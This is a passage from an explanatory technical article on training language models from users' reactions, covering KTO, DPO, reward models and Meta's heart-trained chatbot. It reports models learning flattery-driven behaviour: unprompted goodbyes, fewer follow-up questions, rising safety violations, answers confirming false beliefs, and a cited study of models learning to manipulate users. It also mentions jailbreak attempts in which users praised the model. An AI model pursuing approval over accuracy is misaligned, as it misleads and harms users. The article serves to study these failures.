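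Another weakness is that Kongsilp decided how the simulated users would behave, including that they would give up politely half the time when the model bought nothing. The instructions for labelling the third reader's training data also contained an example almost identical to the give-up quoted above. The experiments are convincing evidence that polite reactions can ruin a small model's training, but they can't show how often this would happen in a real product.

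### When the user cannot see the result

Reading reactions more accurately does not help if the user is misinformed. This was the problem in Kongsilp's customer-service test, where 80% of the lessons were failures that users had given thanks for. Before any training, Kongsilp compared the third reader's verdicts with the true outcomes of 292 conversations. For a retail shop, the reader found approval after 50% of successes and 6% of failures. For an airline, it found approval after 6% of successes and 30% of failures.

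In the error model, *a* + *b* is 0.56 for the shop and 1.24 for the airline. Because the airline's sum is above 1, approval of its agent was evidence of failure. One likely reason is that the agent should have refused some airline requests, and customers rarely thank an agent for a refusal. The exact rates are uncertain because the reader found only 34 approvals in all the conversations.

When the larger models trained on these reactions for 30 days, their success rate on airline tasks fell from 25% to 2%. When they trained on true outcomes instead, it rose from 28% to 35%. Across all the tasks tested, however, success fell with both kinds of feedback, from 23% to 4% with reactions and from 23% to 13% with true outcomes. About three-quarters of the correct lessons came from the airline, which may have narrowed the models' skills. The difference between the two kinds of feedback is large on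 airline tasks, but with only three runs for each, the overall difference is not statistically significant.

### Who reacts

Kongsilp's simulated shoppers stayed silent after about a fifth of the attempts, but most real users almost never give a rating. In *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), 372 Google developers using a coding assistant rated only 0.6% of about 36,000 turns. A language model that checked the developers' next messages for satisfaction or frustration found negative sentiment in about 7% of turns and positive sentiment in about 1%. Users have more reason to complain than to praise, because a complaint can get them a better answer.

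This kind of selection can distort an approval rate even if every rating is correct. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are good, and users press thumbs up on 1% of the good ones and thumbs down on 5% of the bad ones. The product records 8 positive ratings and 10 negative ones, so the approval rate is 44% even though 80% of the answers are good. If a more prominent button doubled the number of positive ratings, approval would rise to 62% without any change in the answers.

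Users who react also differ from those who don't. A developer's past accept rate helps predict their next verdict, and *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* finds a similar link with a project's past accept rate. Unless the company corrects for how many answers each user rates, a user who rates fifty has fifty times as much influence on training as a user who rates one.

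Praise can mean different things in different products, and in some chat logs it comes from the users a company would least want to learn from. Liu and colleagues examined conversations from LMSYS, where people mostly come to compare models, and WildChat, where they use a free chatbot for everyday tasks. In LMSYS, requests that led to praise were of lower quality than average. Many were attempts to get around the model's safety rules, with users praising the model to encourage harmful answers. In WildChat, requests that led to praise had the highest average quality.

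### Ratings and searches on eBay

An early study of real users found that their behavior was more useful than their ratings. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) examined star ratings for machine-translated product titles on eBay. Half of the rated titles had five stars. For a sample of 1,000 titles, the users' ratings had no correlation (−0.05) with those of three bilingual experts. Users may have been rating the product, its picture or their purchase instead of the translation. The experts also agreed poorly with one another, so part of the problem was that the titles were hard to rate.

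Using the ratings directly as rewards gave the same translation quality as using randomly shuffled ratings. When a Spanish-speaking user searched for a product and clicked on a translated title, the researchers instead rewarded each word of the title that matched the user's search words. This raised the score on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with reference translations, from 28.4 to 34.5.

Most of that gain came from training on product titles, which the original model had never seen, rather than from the reward. Training on the same logged titles without the word rewards gave a BLEU score of 34.4. The reward had a clearer effect on the translations' use of customers' search words, which rose from 63% to 68%. The search signal was still better than the star ratings, because it identified particular words that users wanted and came from people trying to find something.

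### How much can be learned from real chats

Recent work tries to extract similar signals from users' replies to chatbots. The first difficulty is recognising these signals. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to label each reply as positive feedback, negative feedback or neither, and 55% of its labels were correct. Newer models should do better, but tone remains difficult to classify. Kongsilp used a 32-billion-parameter model to write politely unhappy and sarcastic reactions, and the same model later classified about half of them as approval.

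Training on the extracted verdicts has had mixed results. Liu and colleagues used feedback from WildChat to train two small models toward the kinds of answers users had praised and away from the kinds they had complained about. On a benchmark of difficult real requests, one model's score rose from −19.0 to 11.7, while the other's fell from 26.0 to 24.3.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that such tests underestimate the value of feedback. They asked two models to revise answers that users had complained about in real chats. The larger model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without seeing the complaint and in 89% with it. Seeing the complaint raised the smaller model's rate from 26% to 53%. But when another language model compared the two revisions, it usually preferred the one written without the complaint. When only the revision written with the complaint had fixed the problem, the judging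 model still chose that revision just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

This is a good reason to distrust evaluations that rely on such comparisons. The fix rates are less certain, because they measure whether a revision addressed the complaint, which favours a model that has read the complaint. On real chats, human checks agreed only weakly with the automatic measure. The experiment also covers only what users wrote in their complaints, not praise, so it gives little support to training on a yes or no alone.

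*WildReward* (2026) reports a more favourable result for extracted verdicts. It trained a reward model on 186,000 instances of feedback from WildChat, and reports better calibration and more consistent scores across different requests. However, the model that labelled reactions for Kongsilp classed about half of a sample from this dataset as unclear. A predictor trained on such data may learn what pleases users without learning whether the answers were good.

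### Approval of conversations that may harm the user

Ratings of Anthropic's assistant Claude suggest that users sometimes approve of answers that are bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, replace their moral judgments with Claude's, or lead them to act against their own values. Examples include conversations in which Claude confirms a user's belief in a conspiracy or writes every message a user sends to a romantic partner. The most common kind of severe case, involving false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary conversations.

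The researchers then ran automatic classifiers on more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. For all three kinds of harm, conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Approval was also above average where the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average where users had apparently acted against their values or accepted a judgment that wasn't their own, and those conversations often contained expressions of regret. This may be because users give lower ratings once they notice harm, and they can't recognise a belief as false while they still hold it.

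The comparison is observational, so it doesn't show that the risky behaviour caused the higher ratings. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. Selection may also matter, because Sharma and colleagues note that people who submit ratings differ from Claude's users in general. They add that as models make fewer basic errors, complaints about those errors may make up a smaller share of the ratings.

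They also tested a standard preference model, a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite risky replies, then used the preference model to select among them. Stronger selection barely changed the share of risky answers. The preference model therefore did not show the clear bias that the raw ratings would suggest, but it did not reliably protect users either.

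## Updating the model from yes-or-no labels

Once a product has turned users' reactions into labels, training uses the labels to change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine the probabilities of its outputs. Three methods do this without first training a second model to predict users' reactions.

| Method | Input | Update | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | Verdicts on the current model's outputs | Raises or lowers each output's probability according to its advantage | Goes wrong on old data |
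| Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) | Any log of approved and rejected outputs | Makes approved outputs likelier and rejected ones less likely, up to a limit | Makes no allowance for how hard each request was |
| Filtering | Approved outputs only | Imitates them | Learns nothing from rejections |

### The policy gradient

A *gradient* lists, for every weight, how fast some quantity changes as that weight increases. The *policy gradient* is the gradient of the model's average reward. In the form that Lambert gives, simplified to one verdict per output, it is

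∇*J*(θ) = E[ *A* ∇ log π(*y* | *x*) ]

- θ stands for the weights, *J*(θ) for the average reward the model earns with them, and ∇ for the gradient.
- *x* is the context, *y* is the output, and π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives this output in this context.
- *A* is the advantage, the reward minus the baseline.
- E means the average over the contexts that users bring and the outputs that the current model produces in them.

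Each training step adds a small multiple of this gradient to the weights. The logarithm corrects for how often each output appears. The gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π, so common outputs, which appear in many examples, get a smaller update from each one.

A model with a single weight, θ, is enough to show the arithmetic. The weight sets only the probability of showing a suggestion, which is 1/(1 + e^−θ). At θ = 0 this is 50%, and the gradient of log π is +0.5 for showing a suggestion and −0.5 for showing nothing. The calculation uses the threshold reward from Cursor's example (+0.75 for an acceptance, −0.25 for a rejection, 0 for showing nothing), no baseline, and a step size of 0.1.

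If the user accepts, θ changes by 0.1 × 0.75 × 0.5 = +0.0375, and the probability of showing a suggestion rises to 50.9%. If the user rejects, θ changes by 0.1 × (−0.25) × 0.5 = −0.0125, and the probability falls to 49.7%. When the acceptance rate is at the 25% threshold, the updates cancel on average. In a real model, the same calculation runs for every weight at once, and the gradient of log π is the sum of the gradients of the output tokens' log-probabilities.

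### Why the verdicts have to be fresh

The formula averages over the current model's outputs, so it gives wrong results when applied to another model's outputs. Suppose the one-weight model earned a reward of 1 whatever it did, so it had nothing to learn. Before multiplying by the step size, half of its own outputs would push θ up by 0.5 and half would push it down by 0.5, so the pushes would cancel. If we instead used a log from an older version that showed a suggestion 80% of the time, the average push would be 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.3. The model would learn to show more suggestions only because the older version showed them more often.

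The same cancellation makes a baseline harmless on fresh data, because the pushes added by subtracting a constant from every reward cancel out. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* that this fails on old data, where the choice of baseline changes the direction of the average update as well as its noise.

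Cursor therefore collects new accept-or-reject feedback after each update. Jackson and colleagues report that deploying a new version of Cursor's code-suggestion model and gathering the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. About 25 to 33 million requests arrive in that time, although many produce no suggestion.

Cursor updates its coding agent Composer in a cycle that takes about five hours. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version, and Cursor converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. It then calculates new weights and runs the updated model on tests, including its own CursorBench, to check whether anything has got worse. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and the cycle starts again. Jackson and colleagues say that training on older data would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

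In a live comparison for Composer 1.5, this training raised the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. It is unclear how much of these modest gains came from using fresh data, because Cursor published no comparison with the same training on older data.

Some evidence suggests that freshness matters less than the formula implies. *Humanline* (2025) modified three training methods, including KTO, to imitate how people misperceive probabilities. At following instructions, the modified methods trained on old data from other models matched the same methods trained on fresh data. In mathematical reasoning, they could generate new answers up to 64 times less often without performing worse. Neither test used live users' verdicts, but the results are a reason to try less frequent schedules before building a two-hour one.

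### Reusing old logs

Most companies release a new model only every few months, so their logs come from versions they no longer train. Researchers call such records *logged bandit feedback*, after a gambler who learns only what the slot machine he played pays. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015), an early study of how to learn from these records, weights each example by the new model's probability of producing the output divided by the old model's. An output that the new model would produce twice as often as the old one counts double. The company must have recorded the old probability or be able to recompute it.

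The correction is exact on average, but outputs that the old model rarely produced can get very large weights. Suppose the old model offered suggestion X once in 1,000 times and Y the rest of the time, while the new model would offer X 20% of the time. Each X in the log gets a weight of 0.2/0.001 = 200, and each Y a weight of about 0.8. If users accept X half the time and Y 30% of the time, the new model's true accept rate is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 30% = 34%. The table shows the accept rate we would estimate from a log of 1,000 suggestions.

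| Accepted X's in the log | Chance of this | Estimated accept rate | Estimate with weights capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 24% | 24% |
| 1 | 30% | 44% | 25% |
| 2 | 8% | 64% | 26% |

The estimates without a cap average 34%, but no single log gives a figure close to that, and one programmer's keystroke can move the result by 20 percentage points. *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2019) notes that the variance of such estimates has no upper limit, and calls capping the weights a classical remedy. The last column shows that capped estimates are stable but almost always too low, so training would undervalue X. According to *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2018), Swaminathan and Joachims, who named this approach, also penalised policies whose estimates vary a lot, which favours new models that stay close to what the log covers.

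The problem is worse for language models because an output's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If an update makes each token of a 100-token answer 5% more likely, the weight for the whole answer is 1.05^100, or about 131. Common training methods therefore use a separate ratio for each token. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), as Lambert describes it, stops raising a token's probability once it is, say, 20% higher than when the model produced the token, and stops lowering it at a similar limit. This works for data that is a few updates old. After months of changes to the model, many tokens would already be outside the limits.

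### Why thumbs don't fit methods built on pairs

Another family of methods was designed for fixed datasets. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which takes two answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. DPO measures both probabilities against a *reference model*, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this training.

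DPO needs the pair because, in its theory, an answer's reward is the sum of a term that the model can compute from its own probabilities and an unknown term that depends only on the prompt. The unknown term is roughly how good an answer the reference model would be expected to give. It cancels when DPO compares two answers to the same prompt. It remains when there is only a thumbs-up on a single answer, and pairing that answer with a disliked answer to someone else's question would leave two different unknown terms. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), which uses repeated rounds of KTO to study how models learn to manipulate users, notes that most of the free feedback companies receive is thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings rather than pairs.

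### How KTO works

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for single labelled answers. A *loss* is a number that training tries to lower. For each example it is

- λ⁺ − λ⁺ σ(β(*r* − *z*)) if the user approved the answer
- λ⁻ − λ⁻ σ(β(*z* − *r*)) if the user rejected it

The quantity *r* is the logarithm of the answer's probability under the model divided by its probability under the reference model. It starts at 0 if training begins from the reference model, and rises by about 0.69 each time the answer's probability doubles. The function σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e^−*u*) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Lowering the loss therefore raises *r* for approved answers and lowers it for rejected ones.

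The *reference point* *z* measures how far the model has drifted from the reference model overall. In theory, it is the average of *r* over answers that the current model would give, but calculating this takes a lot of computation. In practice, KTO pairs each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt, averages *r* over these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative result with 0. If the model makes an approved answer more likely by making all answers of that kind more likely, even for unrelated prompts, *z* rises along with *r* and the loss barely improves. The model therefore makes progress only by learning what made the answer suit its prompt. When Ethayarajh and colleagues removed *z*, scores fell by 4.0 points on a test of school mathematics and by 3.6 on a set of hard reasoning tasks.

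An example has the largest effect on the model when *r* equals *z*, and the constant β, typically 0.1, controls how quickly that effect shrinks as *r* moves away from *z*. Suppose an approved answer is 500 tokens long and training has made each token about 10% more likely, so that *r* is about 48. With *z* at 0, the effect is down to 3% of its maximum. This is the main difference from the policy gradient, which also raises log π for approved answers and lowers it for rejected ones, but would keep doing so for as long as the example stayed in the training data.

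KTO also largely ignores an approved answer if the model still gives it a far lower probability than the reference model does. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as protection against wrong labels, because an approved answer that contradicts everything else in the data may well be mislabeled. They acknowledge that it may also be a difficult example the model needs to learn from, and suggest a smaller β and more passes through the data when KTO learns too little.

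KTO is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who theorized that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly. Their theory is a weak reason to trust KTO's loss function because it describes gambles with money, and Ethayarajh and colleagues think people almost certainly judge text differently. The experiments are a better reason. One 7-billion-parameter model scored 40.0 in mathematics when trained with DPO and 53.5 when trained with KTO on the same answers, unpaired. With only one answer per prompt, as in a live product, KTO had half the data and the model still scored 50.0. But these labels came from splitting up preference pairs, so they were cleaner than most thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

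### When one label is much commoner

The weights λ⁺ and λ⁻ compensate for a large imbalance between approvals and rejections. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting them so that the total weight of the approved examples (λ⁺ times their number) is 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of the rejected ones (λ⁻ times their number). With one approval for every ten rejections, λ⁻ would be 1 and λ⁺ between 10 and 15. Nam and colleagues classified replies to Google's coding assistant and found about seven negatives for each positive, which would require a λ⁺ of 7 to 10.5 if λ⁻ is again 1. Where avoiding bad outputs matters more than producing good ones, as in preventing abusive language, the total weight of the rejections should probably be larger.

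To test the rule, the researchers threw away 90% of the approved examples and set λ⁺ to 13.33. The resulting model still did better than one trained with DPO on the full data.

Weighting the two labels differently does not help if approvals and rejections come from different kinds of request. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that writes well and codes badly. Its thumbs-up are mostly about writing and its thumbs-down mostly about code, so the labels carry more information about the subject than about what separates a good answer from a bad one. The paper's method, BCO, trains a small classifier to predict from the prompt alone whether the label was positive. It then weights each rejected example by the estimated chance of a thumbs-up divided by the chance of a thumbs-down. A rejected answer gets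 a weight of 0.25 if it was to a coding prompt with a 20% chance of a thumbs-up, and 4 if it was to a writing prompt with an 80% chance.

Reweighting the rejected examples makes the two sets of prompts comparable, but it gives less weight to complaints in the area where the model is weakest. Jung and colleagues also tried reweighting the approved examples instead. This gave the best result of any method on one of three datasets but did worse than no correction on another, so it is unclear which set developers should reweight.

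### KTO against its rivals

BCO also replaces KTO's reference point with the midpoint between the average *r* of approved examples and the average *r* of rejected ones. In tests with mismatched prompts, BCO beat KTO for two models and three datasets. KTO failed to improve the smaller, 1.6-billion-parameter model on two of the three datasets. In *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) find that BCO's midpoint drifts towards one label when that label dominates the batches. They prevent this by keeping a separate running average for each label.

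Richemond and colleagues object to something more basic. KTO uses one reference point for a whole batch, which amounts to assuming that the unknown term for each prompt is always the same. An approval for answering an easy question then counts as much as one for a question that usually gets complaints. Their method, Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), trains a second network to estimate this term, *V*(*x*), for each prompt *x*. It then minimises the square of

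*R* − *V*(*x*) − τ*r*

where *R* is the reward and τ is a constant that controls how far the model may move from the reference model. If an answer earned more than *V*(*x*), training raises its probability until τ*r* makes up the difference.

A judge model preferred DRO's answers to KTO's in 63.4% of comparisons for a model with 770 million parameters and in 57.5% for one with 3 billion. However, DRO had an advantage because the dataset contained numerical scores, which it used in full, while KTO used only whether each score was above the batch average. With real thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels, both methods would have the same information. A test comparing two versions of DRO is more convincing. Estimating one value for a whole batch instead of one per prompt cut DRO's win rate against the starting model from 76.6% to 72.1%.

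Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence from a live product in *ToolRec*. They trained the part of a phone assistant that suggests what the user might ask next. The phone maker OPPO tested each version of the model on 5% of its traffic for a week in April 2026. The researchers could not use DPO because no two users saw different suggestions for the same conversation.

| Model | Click rate | Suggestions judged relevant |
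|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.95% | 97.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 30.98% | 95.9% |
| KTO | 31.67% | 95.6% |
| KTO with weighted examples | 31.98% | 95.7% |

With over a million clicks per model, KTO's gain is very unlikely to be due to chance, while the gain from ordinary fine-tuning could easily be. Plain KTO helped only the users who click often. Among those who rarely click, the click rate fell from 9.39% to 9.04%. The weighted version adjusts for how often each person clicks. It gives more weight to a click from someone who rarely clicks and to a non-click from someone who often does, and it raised the rate for rare clickers to 9.45%. It also gives more weight to clicks on suggestions that operate the phone, such as freeing up storage. Relevance fell in all three trained models. Each fall is small for a sample of 1,000 suggestions, but the pattern fits a model that has learned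 to suggest what people tap, even when it is less relevant to what they asked.

Newer work also finds KTO competitive with DPO where both can be used. *Bathys* (2026) trained web-search agents with KTO on labelled runs and with DPO on the same runs arranged into pairs. KTO produced the stronger and more stable model, though the paper cautions that the two methods received the data in different forms. Results on real chat feedback are less encouraging, as Liu and colleagues got their mixed scores by training on WildChat with KTO. The choice of loss seems to matter less than whether the labels mean what the developer thinks they mean. For unpaired thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, KTO is a reasonable default, and DRO's separate estimate for each prompt is the improvement with the clearest rationale.

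### Imitating only the approved outputs

The simplest method discards every rejected output and trains the model to reproduce the others, as Kongsilp did each night. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) studies this method, which it calls filtered fine-tuning, alongside a policy gradient and KTO, and also drops outputs with neutral feedback. Filtered fine-tuning needs no reference model or baseline. It is also unlikely to damage the model, because it never trains the model to make an output less likely. Doing that repeatedly can shift probability to something worse.

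Ignoring rejections does little harm when the data is constantly fresh and the steps are small, because filtering is then a policy gradient without a baseline, which has the same average drift as one with a baseline. It does more harm when a company trains thoroughly on one log. In the earlier example with suggestions A and B, users accepted 14 of 20 A's and 16 of 80 B's. A model that imitates the accepted suggestions perfectly will offer A 47% of the time, and more training on them won't raise that share. If the company deploys the model and filters again, the share rises to 75%, and after a third round to 91%. The company could have learned how much better A was from the rejections in the first log, since users turned down 64 of the 80 B's but only 6 of the 20 A's.

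Filtering also can't teach a model when to stay silent. Nobody accepts an empty suggestion, so the accepted examples always show the model suggesting something, and training on them undoes the effect of the threshold reward. Filtering also removes the requests that the model always fails, so a model that writes well and codes badly will train mostly on writing and get little practice at coding.

### A live user judges one answer

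The most popular algorithms for training on automatic checks compute their baseline from several answers to the same prompt, which live products can't do. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the advantage of each answer is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts at a programming task pass the tests, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.46, so each success gets an advantage of +1.62 and each failure gets −0.54.

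A programmer sees one suggestion, presses Tab to accept it or doesn't, and moves on. In a group of one, the average reward equals the suggestion's own reward, so the advantage, which is the difference between them, is always 0 and the model learns nothing from the verdict. *Li²SAO* (2026) notes that the same happens in larger groups whenever all the rewards are equal. Showing the programmer eight versions in turn would change the product, and the later verdicts would depend on the earlier ones.

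RLinf faced this problem when reproducing Cursor's setup and used no baseline. It trained with PPO on the raw reward, which made updates noisier, and relied on PPO's limits to prevent large mistakes. The team could still run GRPO with groups of eight for comparison, but only because a language model simulated the users.

Using the average of recent verdicts as the baseline is an easy improvement, but it ignores context. With an overall accept rate of 30%, every acceptance has an advantage of +0.70, whether the suggestion was an obvious closing bracket or a difficult function. A baseline that used each context's accept rate, say 90% for the bracket and 10% for the function, would give advantages of +0.10 and +0.90.

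*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces the group with a record of past results. The version that *Skip-Connected Rollouts for Mid-Trajectory Rewards in GRPO* (2026) describes keeps a running average for each prompt and moves it part of the way towards each new reward. If the average is 0.30 and the step is a tenth of the gap, an acceptance raises it to 0.37. The advantage uses the old average, 0.30, so that an answer doesn't influence its own baseline. This method suits a fixed set of mathematics problems, which recur during training. A half-written program almost never recurs in exactly the same state, so a code editor would have to group similar contexts, for example by programming language and the user's past accept rate.

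A learned baseline does this grouping automatically. PPO normally includes a second network that predicts the reward from the context, and DRO's *V*(*x*) plays a similar role for old logs. The extra network takes memory and its errors add noise, but it can give a sensible baseline for a context it has never seen. A network that also takes the answer as input can score eight answers to a request when the user saw only one. This makes GRPO possible again, provided the network predicts correctly for answers no user has judged.

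## Training a predictor of user approval

A *reward model* is a network that predicts whether a user would approve of a given answer in a given conversation. Developers train it on past user reactions, then use it to score answers no user has judged. They train the chat model to produce answers with high predicted approval, without waiting for new user feedback at each step.

A reward model can score every output, including the great majority that users never react to. This lets a company compare several answers to the same prompt, as GRPO requires, and test a new chat model on stored prompts before releasing it. But users already approve some bad answers, and the reward model adds a second source of error because it sometimes mispredicts what users would approve. Training exploits both kinds of error. For example, if four candidate answers would please users equally, choosing the one with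 the highest score means choosing the one the reward model overrates most.

The reward model also has less information than someone watching the user. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) finds that users' behaviour adds information about their satisfaction with AI-written search summaries, beyond what the text of the response provides. When the reward model scores a new candidate answer, no user has read it yet, so there is no behaviour to observe.

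### Why Meta chose hearts

Han and colleagues' study of Meta's chatbot is the fullest public account of this method. The researchers wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to read as positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. They compared hearts, thumbs up and thumbs down by how well each predicted *retention*, defined as whether a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after first using the chatbot. They controlled for factors such as how many prompts the user sent on the first day.

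A ten-percentage-point increase in the rate at which users gave hearts on their first day was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs up and 7% lower odds for thumbs down. These are only correlations. People who like chatbots may both give more hearts and come back more often, regardless of what the answers are like.

### Training the reward model

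A million ordinary messages would contain only about 1,000 hearts, so Han and colleagues raised the number to 100,000, or 10%, in their million training examples. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest prompt, the chatbot's response, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. The reward model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with an output layer that gives a probability instead of text.

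Training minimised the *cross-entropy loss*. If the model predicts a heart with probability *q*, the loss is −log *q* when the user gave a heart and −log(1 − *q*) when the user did not. A prediction of 0.2 gives a loss of 1.61 if there was a heart and 0.22 if there was not. Over many similar examples, the average loss is lowest when *q* equals the share of examples with hearts.

On 5,000 later conversations, the reward model had an AUROC of 0.85, meaning that if we pick one message with a heart and one without at random, the model scores the first higher 85% of the time. But the two messages usually come from different conversations, so the model could do well just by recognising the kinds of conversation that attract hearts. To be useful for training a chatbot, it has to distinguish between different answers to the same prompt.

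Han and colleagues tested whether this skill can be learned from single labelled answers. They took a public dataset of answer pairs, kept one random answer from each pair, and labelled it as preferred or rejected. A reward model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at choosing between two answers than one trained on the full pairs. This is encouraging, but the test was easier than the real task because the random selection meant that the prompt gave no clue to the label.

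A missing heart is also ambiguous. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) models the chance of a positive reaction as the probability that the user is satisfied times the probability that a satisfied user reacts. The second probability varies by subject. For example, people often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy a good reply in casual conversation. The paper's method estimates both probabilities and worked well on simulated feedback. However, a 20% chance of satisfaction with a 50% chance of reacting gives the same 10% reaction rate as a 50% chance of satisfaction with a 20% chance of reacting, so separating the two depends on assumptions that the log alone can't confirm.

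### How oversampling distorts the scores

Oversampling hearts makes sense because they carry most of the information. Wang, Zhang and Wang prove in *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* that when positives are very rare, a model's precision depends on the number of positives in the training data, not on the total number of examples. Developers can therefore discard most negatives with almost no loss of precision, as long as the remaining ones still far outnumber the positives.

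The drawback is that the model learns the share of hearts in its training data, which is far too high. There are naturally about 999 messages without a heart for each one with a heart, but only nine in Meta's training set. This multiplies the odds of a heart by 999/9 = 111. If the model's score is *q*, the real probability is

*q* / (*q* + 111(1 − *q*)).

| Score | Real chance of a heart |
|---|---|
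| 10% | 0.1% |
| 25% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 7.5% |

The distortion doesn't affect training that only uses the scores to pick the best of several answers, because a higher score still means a higher chance of a heart. But it causes errors when the size of the score matters, as with Cursor's 25% threshold, where a model with uncorrected scores would show suggestions that had a 0.3% chance of acceptance.

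Comparing chatbots by their average uncorrected scores can also rank them wrongly. Suppose chatbot A scores 50% on one prompt and 5% on another, while chatbot B scores 30% on both. B has the higher average score, 30% against 27.5%. After correction, A's average chance of a heart is 0.47% and B's is 0.38%, so A would get more hearts. The distortion also affects a weighted sum of several rewards, because it changes how much helpfulness one extra heart is worth.

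Experiments with simpler classifiers show the same pattern. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) discarded negatives until the two classes were the same size. The average gap between predicted and actual frequencies rose from about 5 to 19 percentage points, while the classifiers' ability to rank examples barely changed. Part of the damage came from having less training data. Developers can correct the scores with the formula above or by adjusting them on a sample with natural proportions. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of resampling methods, notes that if developers only need better yes-or-no decisions, moving the threshold achieves the same result as resampling and leaves the probabilities intact.

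### Predicting hearts before release

Han and colleagues checked their reward model against ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained to get hearts. They averaged its scores for each version's answers to the same 10,000 prompts, then compared these averages with the changes in how often users gave hearts in live tests. The correlation was 0.95, which is strong even though the small number of versions makes anything from about 0.80 to 0.99 plausible. It also suggests that the distortion from oversampling did little harm to these averages.

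The researchers recommend using the score to block releases that would lower the heart rate, alongside separate checks for helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. But the score may not predict well for models trained against it, even if it has done so for models that weren't.

### Training three versions of the chatbot

The next step was to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with three rewards. The helpfulness and safety rewards came from models trained on annotators' choices between pairs of answers, and the third was the predicted chance of a heart. Each reward had its own prompts. The helpfulness and safety weights were 0.7 and 0.3 in every version. The heart weight was 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive one.

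For each prompt, the chatbot generated four answers, and training made it more likely to produce the one with the highest score. This process repeated for around 10,000 steps, with the updated chatbot generating new answers each time. A *KL penalty* limited how far the chatbot's output probabilities could move from those of the original model.

Han and colleagues then randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

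| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

In a million messages, the aggressive version would get about 1,280 hearts and the baseline 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for this gain is 19% to 37%. For the moderate version, it is 1% to 19%, so that gain could be very small. Both intervals are somewhat too narrow because the calculation treats prompts as independent, although the same person often sends several.

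The paper's figures of 4% and 16% for the helpfulness losses mean little because the zero point of such a score is arbitrary. The size of the difference is a better guide. If the scores follow the scale implied by the reward model's training, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time, which is a noticeable but not drastic loss. Safety violations rose by about an eighth in relative terms on prompts designed to provoke them. The claim in the paper's introduction that training maintained helpfulness and safety is therefore overstated.

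### What the reward model had learned

In manual checks, the reward model gave high scores to warm, encouraging messages, especially those that ended a conversation. It was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. It also gave low scores to some justified refusals, since users rarely put a heart on a refusal. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this bias.

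A model trained on user feedback need not be weak on facts. *WildReward*, which learned from what users wrote in their next messages, did better than conventional reward models on a test of correctness. It attributes this to people's tendency to complain about long answers that are wrong. Such complaints are better evidence about accuracy than hearts are.

Training on predicted hearts made the chatbot more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Its answers stayed about the same length, but both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The aggressive version also overused farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" In one example, the chatbot answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting, and this reply scored highly. In another, a user repeatedly typed gibberish and got a new goodbye each time.

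The farewells came from a real pattern in the data. Users often give a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. But the chatbot learned to say goodbye even when the user wasn't leaving. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, instead of adding the two scores together. A goodbye would then earn a reward only when it was also helpful.

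### Whether more hearts meant more satisfaction

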